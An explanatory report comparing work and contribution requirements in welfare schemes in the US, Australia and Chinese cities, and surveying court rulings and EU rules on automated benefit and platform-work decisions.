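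A person can meet the requirement by doing 80 hours a month of work, community service, a work programme or a combination of these, by studying at least half-time, or by earning $580 a month. The income threshold equals 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, so someone paid $20 an hour reaches it in 29 hours, while a volunteer needs all 80. Because the income rule uses pay as a proxy for activity, better-paid hours count for more.

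Franco (2026) lists exemptions from the Medicaid work requirements for pregnant women, Tribal members, veterans with a total disability rating, people already meeting the work rules of some other benefits, and people who are "medically frail". *Medicaid Work Requirements Start No Later Than January 1, 2027* (Paluzzi, 2026) adds parents and caretakers of a child of 13 or younger or of a person with a disability. The law exempts these caregivers but does not count care as work. When a mother's child turns 14, she loses the exemption, and the hours she spends looking after that child do not count towards her required 80 hours.

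The computer checks matter more than the list of activities because they determine who has to submit proof. States can look for earnings in employers' wage reports or commercial payroll databases, and for illness in medical claims. States then contact only the people these records do not cover.

States were unevenly prepared for Medicaid's new work requirements in late 2026. On 13 November CMS let them wait until the end of June 2027 to deny or end coverage, though they must still assess everyone from January. States have until 11 December to decide whether to delay. About a dozen had said they would, while Iowa, whose rule was due to start on 1 December, had said it would not, according to ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). An executive at Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run Medicaid, said some states were vulnerable because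 their computer systems were decades old. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to reverse the requirements.

The same law widened the work requirement in SNAP, the federal food aid program, and participation fell by 14%, from 41.7 million people in June 2025 to 35.9 million in August 2026. It fell by about half in Arizona, where state officials blamed their own difficulties in applying the new rules. The national figure doesn't distinguish people who found work from those who gave up on the forms, but the fall was faster than forecasters had expected.

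### Nebraska's early start

Nebraska applied its Medicaid work requirement to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing enrollees from 1 July, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. According to Nebraska DHHS's *Medicaid Work Requirements*, staff first search the state's records. If these do not settle the matter, the state writes to the person, who may lose coverage if they do not reply within 30 days. The state's Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, says in Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump’s Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026) that the records settle about 74% of cases and that staff review each denial several times. If every state's records settled the same share, around 5 million people would still have to send evidence, and from 2027 most would have to renew twice a year.

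Nebraska Appleseed's *Medicaid Expansion Work Requirements* reports that the state had refused 557 applications and removed 533 people by the end of August. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), 92% of the people removed had failed to supply requested information. The centre, a critic of work requirements, calls this red tape, and Galewitz (2026), in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*, reaches the same conclusion. The figures show that the state rarely established that a person was idle, but some of the people who failed to reply may not have met the rule, since someone who had done nothing might also ignore the letter. Only a survey like the one in Arkansas could separate them from people who had met it. A further 4,434 applicants could not enrol for "any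 other reason", and the state had not explained how many of those cases were also due to paperwork.

At renewal, 2,449 people kept coverage because of their activities, and 97% of them did so by earning at least $580 a month. The other 75 or so qualified through volunteering, study, training or recorded hours. De Wispelaere and Stirton predicted this outcome for a low-cost participation income with a real test of participation.

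Illness is harder to detect than wages. Nebraska exempts people automatically if their medical records show both a serious diagnosis and a sign of severity, such as a hospital stay or an order for a wheelchair. This check could miss patients who are just starting treatment. Eli McCreary of Omaha had recently been diagnosed with kidney cancer when a hospital told him he was no longer insured, and a call centre said he had not met the work requirement, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). Under the federal rule, people can declare that they are too ill to work during 2027, but from 2028 they will need proof. More than two dozen states have sued to block that standard.

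Gonshorowski regards the number of appeals as the best sign of whether the state is making mistakes, but many mistakes will not lead to appeals. The 22 Arkansans who wrongly thought they had failed the test would have seen no reason to appeal. Nebraska sent more than 75,000 letters, but a reporter who called its helpline waited about half an hour, was cut off once and had trouble reaching the Spanish-language line.

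### Australia's monthly points

Since July 2022, Australia's employment service, Workforce Australia, has given most jobseekers a target of up to 100 activity points a month, along with a minimum number of job applications. On the scale announced at the start, an application earned 5 points and an interview 20. Training, voluntary work and unpaid placements also earn points. The employment department sets the values, and people with caring duties or limited capacity to work can have a lower target or none.

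The points only loosely measure effort to find work. A jobseeker can meet the monthly target with twenty hopeless applications, while one well-chosen application that leads to an interview earns 25 points. Jobseekers who are short of points near the end of the month therefore have a reason to send applications that employers will have to read and reject.

Software can suspend the payment of someone who misses an activity target or an appointment, without anyone first reviewing the case. Officials normally restore the money once the person complies, but someone with no savings may miss the rent in the meantime. Repeated failures can lead to the loss of one week's payment, then two weeks', and finally to cancellation. A missed task may be due to idleness, a text message that never arrived or an error by the private company managing the jobseeker's case, and evaluators can't distinguish these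 causes from the number of suspensions alone.

In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the government's automated process had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between April 2022 and July 2024. A 2022 change to the law required officials to consider a person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but the process continued to cancel payments without that step. Officials in the Robodebt scheme had also relied on a calculation when the law required them to look at the individual.

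A review by Deloitte, also published in 2025, found that nobody could clearly trace the system's rules back to the legislation. Deloitte then had to refund part of its fee because the report, prepared partly with AI, cited works that did not exist. The corrected version kept its main findings.

### Chinese cities' points for settlement and schools

China's household registration system, or *hukou*, ties many public services to the town where a family is registered. When people move to a large city for work, their children may be unable to attend a state school there or sit the entrance exam for senior secondary school. Several cities let migrants qualify for these services by collecting points. Shanghai requires 120 points for the fullest rights under its residence permit. Beijing ranks applicants by points and grants local registration to roughly the top 6,000 a year.

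City governments set these scales to attract the residents they want. Beijing has given 3 points for each year of social insurance payments and 37 for a doctorate, so a cleaner who has paid in for 12 years gets 36 points, one fewer than someone gets for a doctorate. Paying a lot of income tax has earned extra points, and tax offences have lost applicants points. Guangzhou has also rewarded volunteering and blood donation, but capped those points so that they could not make up for a weak record of formal employment. Unpaid care earns no points, and it can also hurt an application by interrupting the insurance record.

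These scales come closer to ranking people by their contribution to a city than the American and Australian schemes do, because applicants gain by doing more than the minimum. But much of the score reflects education and formal employment, which depend on opportunities that many migrants never had. Where a city has a quota, some applicants are also rejected however much they do. In Beijing's first round, in 2018, about 125,000 people applied and roughly 19 in 20 failed. If every applicant had worked another year, the threshold would have risen and the same people would have been rejected.

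China has no single "social credit" score for every citizen, though foreign commentators often confuse such schemes with one. This misconception also influenced debate over the EU's ban on social scoring. China's social credit system is mainly a collection of records and blacklists covering companies and individuals. For example, people on the courts' list for refusing to pay judgments can't buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. A few cities have tried scoring residents' conduct. The best known, Rongcheng, started each resident with 1,000 points, adjusted the total for good or bad deeds, and later made participation voluntary. Settlement points are a separate policy that applies only to people seeking registration or school places and uses published scales.

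### Idleness, paperwork and care

The schemes differ most in what a person without a payslip can do to qualify.

| Scheme | What counts | Unpaid care | Main known reason for losing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 2018–19 | Hours of work, job search, training or volunteering | Exempts the carer | Missing monthly reports |
| Georgia, from 2023 | Hours of work, study or volunteering | Ignored at first, later counted for children under six | Not enrolling |
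| United States, from 2027 | Hours, half-time study or $580 in earnings | Exempts carers of younger children and disabled people | Missing information, in Nebraska's first figures |
| Australia, from 2022 | Points for job search, training and work | Can lower the target | Missed tasks and appointments, for varied reasons |
| Beijing and similar cities | Insurance years, education, tax, some volunteering | Earns nothing | Too few points for a limited number of places |

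Only Arkansas provides strong evidence that paperwork caused most of the losses, because it is the only place where researchers asked a sample of the people affected what they had been doing. Nebraska's figures fit the same explanation without proving it. Australia's published suspension figures don't show how many people had made no effort. The Chinese schemes exclude people because of the weights the city has chosen and the number of places it offers, not because of idleness or missing forms.

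Nebraska's experience suggests that using software to find the evidence spares most people the paperwork. The people spared are mainly employees, whose wage data the state receives every quarter. Volunteers and people who work irregularly for cash still have to collect proof and submit it on time.

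## Court rulings and laws

A court or legislature can forbid a scoring system's objective, for instance by ruling that a government may not turn away eligible people to save money. It can instead accept the objective and regulate the procedure, by making the agency publish its criteria, give reasons or let a person review the result. Most rulings and laws on automated benefits and pay regulate procedure, so a government or company can usually keep its objective if it changes its methods.

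### Three courts on welfare checks

The Dutch government used SyRI, a system for linking public records, to look for fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. When bodies such as a municipality and the tax office asked for a project, the social affairs minister combined their records on a group of people. Software gave points for signs of fraud, such as a bank balance that had grown very fast in a year, with more points for rarer signs. Staff reviewed the cases that scored above a threshold, and anyone still under suspicion became the subject of a risk report. The participating bodies could use the report for up to 20 months. The government did not tell people about reports on them, but people could ask to see a register.

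Civil rights groups and a trade union sued the Dutch government over SyRI. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) accepts that fighting fraud was a pressing social need. The court did not require the government to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, although the claimants argued that its projects had achieved little. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls this part of the ruling "somewhat disappointing".

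The judges struck down the SyRI rules because they violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Nobody outside the government could examine the indicators or the model, so people could not defend themselves against a report, and a court could not tell whether the model was biased against poor people or migrants. Staff checks for false positives did not solve this, because the selection method was also secret. The law allowed the minister to use almost any kind of personal data, and no independent body reviewed a project before it began.

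The ruling ended SyRI but left the wider law on sharing data between agencies in force. The Hague District Court also held that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves, and it refused to order the government to disclose its models. A new law with the same aim could therefore be upheld if it opened the indicators to inspection and required independent review.

In Spain, the dispute was about whether outsiders could check the decisions of BOSCO, a government program that determines whether poorer households qualify for a discount on electricity. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a yes, a no or a notice that it could not complete the check. Refused households get no reasons. In 2018 Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code. It obtained the technical specification and test results, but two courts let the government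 withhold the code to protect its intellectual property and the system's security.

Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, ordered the government to hand over the program's code in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). It based the order on the right to public information under Spain's transparency law, read together with the constitution and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The judges reasoned that an error in an automatic system affects everyone in the same position, and that only the code would show whether the program's instructions matched the legal conditions. They also held that a general warning about hackers did not justify secrecy; Spain had already published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app.

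Civio (2025) says the ruling now applies to any program that public administrations use on citizens. The court said only that transparency may sometimes require access to the code, and that courts have to weigh the interests in each case. It didn't decide whether BOSCO applies the law correctly. Source code is most useful for a program like BOSCO, which applies written rules. Robodebt's code would have exposed its income averaging, which Australia's Federal Court later rejected as proof of a debt. For a trained model like Rotterdam's, the code alone would not be enough.

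South Africa's High Court went further and restricted the objective of an automated benefits system. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults aged 18 to 59 who have little or no income. The social security agency accepted applications only online and checked them automatically, searching government databases for signs of other support and asking banks how much money had gone into the applicant's account. Anyone whose account received more than R624 in a month was ineligible.

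Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother to buy school uniforms for his children. The bank check would count it as her income, and she would lose the grant. She could not submit new evidence on appeal, so she could not show what the money was for. Both sides in the case acknowledged that the databases used in the database check were out of date, so a person could appear to have support that had ended.

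In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court of South Africa struck down both checks, as well as the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence. He limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, so the brother's R700 would no longer count. He also declared the R624 limit and the R370 payment invalid because inflation had eroded them. He gave the government four months to plan increases but did not set the amounts. He relied on the constitutional rights to equality and to social assistance.

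Twala accepted that the state may check applications to prevent fraud and exclude people who don't qualify, but he held that it may not write rules that exclude eligible people in order to spend less. The government had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients when more than 18.3 million people qualified.

Two parts of the judgment are open to challenge. Twala inferred that the government had meant to exclude eligible people, partly from the Treasury's warning that a narrower definition of income would cost up to R60 billion more a year, but a badly designed check could exclude them without anyone intending it. His order would also leave the agency with applicants' own declarations and answers to a questionnaire as its main evidence. That would include more people at low cost but test them weakly, which is one of the three outcomes De Wispelaere and Stirton describe for a participation income.

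The government appealed, which under South African law normally suspends an order, so the old rules continue for now. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant, and the government has paused its plan for a permanent replacement until the judgment. At the hearing, the Treasury said that complying with the order could cost up to R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). That is about four times the grant's current cost of R35.5 billion.

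*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the claimants told the judges that 33% of database checks were wrong and that the agency's appeal process rejected 99% of appeals. The high rejection rate is weak evidence that most refusals were correct, because people who appealed could not add the evidence most likely to change the result.

### When a score counts as a decision

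The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed. The person can usually demand human review and contest the result. An organisation might try to avoid these duties by buying the score from another company, or by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

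In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on scores bought from another company, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it, as banks did here by refusing a loan almost every time the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

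In 2020, the Hague judges found that a SyRI risk report seriously affected the person it concerned, but left open whether it was an automated decision. After SCHUFA, the answer would depend on what officials do with the report. Under the same test, if a company scored people's contributions and a ministry paid them accordingly, the company's score would count as a decision even if a ministry employee signed each payment. The GDPR would still allow a parliament to authorise such a scheme by law, as long as the law included safeguards.

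A second ruling, in February 2025, set out what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how they had led to the result. A complicated formula would not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet could, for example, tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. If it considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to show that information to the regulator or a court, which would decide how much she could see.

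Civio needed the code to check whether a program followed the law for everyone. The Austrian woman wanted to know why she had been refused, and the code would have told her little. Similarly, an auditor of a whole contribution payment scheme would need the code, while a person refused a payment would need an explanation of that decision.

### Drivers in the Amsterdam appeal court

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether decisions reviewed by staff can still count as automated. Drivers from Britain and Portugal had sued Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, in the Netherlands, where both companies had their European business. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court held that Uber had not shown that the review was more than symbolic, so the deactivations were automated decisions.

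The court also ordered the companies to explain how they used drivers' data to allocate work and set pay. Ola had to explain scores that estimated each driver's likelihood of fraud. The judges rejected the companies' argument that trade secrecy justified withholding all of this information. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

These rulings helped the drivers find out why they had lost work, but did not restrict what the companies could reward. Uber could still deactivate drivers for the same reasons if a qualified employee reviewed the evidence and made the decision.

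### New rules for platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers, including the self-employed, which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and which factors matter most. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision, and for refusing to pay for a job. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks, and it must correct a decision that violated the worker's rights or pay compensation. Every two years, it must evaluate how its systems affect the people who work through it.

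The directive bars platforms from processing data to infer a worker's emotional state or to predict whether workers will organise or use other basic rights. Platforms also may not use their systems in ways that put undue pressure on their employees. They can still rank couriers by how many offers they accept. Deliveroo's score in Bologna fell when a rider missed a shift but did not predict strikes, so strikers who face a similar score might still have to rely on discrimination law, as the Italian unions did.

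Only Italy, Slovakia, Estonia and Lithuania had put the EU Platform Work Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026. Workers elsewhere generally can't enforce it against a private company until their own country does so. A courier in France or Germany can still use the GDPR, which applies directly, but has to argue that a decision was automated before the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply. The directive's duty to give written reasons does not depend on making that argument.

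In June 2025, the members of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, agreed to negotiate a convention on platform work. The final round of negotiations is planned for June 2026. The convention would be binding only on countries that ratify it.

American rules come mostly from states and cities. Colorado and Minnesota require ride-hailing companies to explain deactivations and let drivers ask for reconsideration. Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, also limits the permitted reasons for deactivation. Companies there must generally give 14 days' notice and have a person review the case. They may not close an account because a worker is seldom available, turns down too many offers or has a low average customer rating, which are three of the main things that platforms score. The ordinance still leaves companies considerable freedom to use these measures when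 deciding who gets the best offers.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk. These include deciding whether people qualify for public benefits, reducing or reclaiming those benefits, allocating work according to individual behaviour, and evaluating workers' performance. Developers of such systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. A public body must assess the effects on people's rights before it starts using one. Employers must tell their workers about the use of these systems, and people affected by a decision can ask what part the system played in it.

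The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply. The duties cover how organisations build, document and supervise a system, so an agency could still use one designed only to find overpayments.

The law also leaves out simple programs that only apply rules people wrote, because it defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output. Income averaging and South Africa's bank check would probably fall outside it, though both harmed very large numbers of people. It is less clear whether the law covers models that only choose whose claims to check, because it lists decisions about eligibility and payment but not selection for review.

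### Would the social scoring ban stop a payment for contribution?

The AI Act bans some uses outright, and one of these bans covers social scoring. It has applied since February 2025 to governments and companies alike, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A system breaks the rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is an AI system that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time.
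- It bases the evaluation on their social behaviour, or on known or predicted personal characteristics.
- The resulting score leads to worse treatment that is either unconnected with the setting the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, a welfare agency would break the rule if, for example, it estimated the risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or from behaviour on social media, because these have no evident connection with the claim. Using relevant data that the agency had lawfully collected for the purpose would not break the rule. A municipality would break it by scoring residents' trustworthiness and withdrawing benefits for minor things such as overdue library books or too little volunteering. The guidelines count favourable treatment of some people as worse treatment of the others,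 so a fund could not avoid the ban by calling its payments rewards. The guidelines do not bind courts.

If an AI system scored people's caregiving or volunteering every month to decide their payments, it would easily meet the first two conditions. Whether it met the third would depend on where the data came from and how much money was at stake.

| Scheme | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules check payrolls and college records for a participation income | Allowed, because the software is not AI under the Act |
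| A published formula divides a fund by people's endorsements of one another | Probably allowed, for the same reason |
| An AI scores care diaries that people submit to the fund, for a small bonus on top of a secure income | Probably allowed, if the criteria are relevant and the differences in pay are modest |
| An AI scores the same diaries, and a low score removes a person's whole income | Probably banned as disproportionate |
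| An AI scores people from their messages, bank records and social media | Probably banned, because the data come from unrelated settings |

The results in the middle of the table are the least certain, because the law does not define how large a difference in pay would be disproportionate. A court might see an extra €100 a month for the best-scoring carers as an ordinary incentive, but a difference of €1,000 would look more like a punishment for not volunteering if people had no other income. A government could also argue that it was evaluating carers for a lawful and specific purpose, which the Act's preamble says the ban should not affect.

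The ban therefore restricts the data and penalties a government can use more than its objective. A government could not cut off a person's income because of what an AI found in their private messages, but it could still pay more to citizens it judged to contribute more, as long as it used relevant evidence and kept the consequences proportionate.
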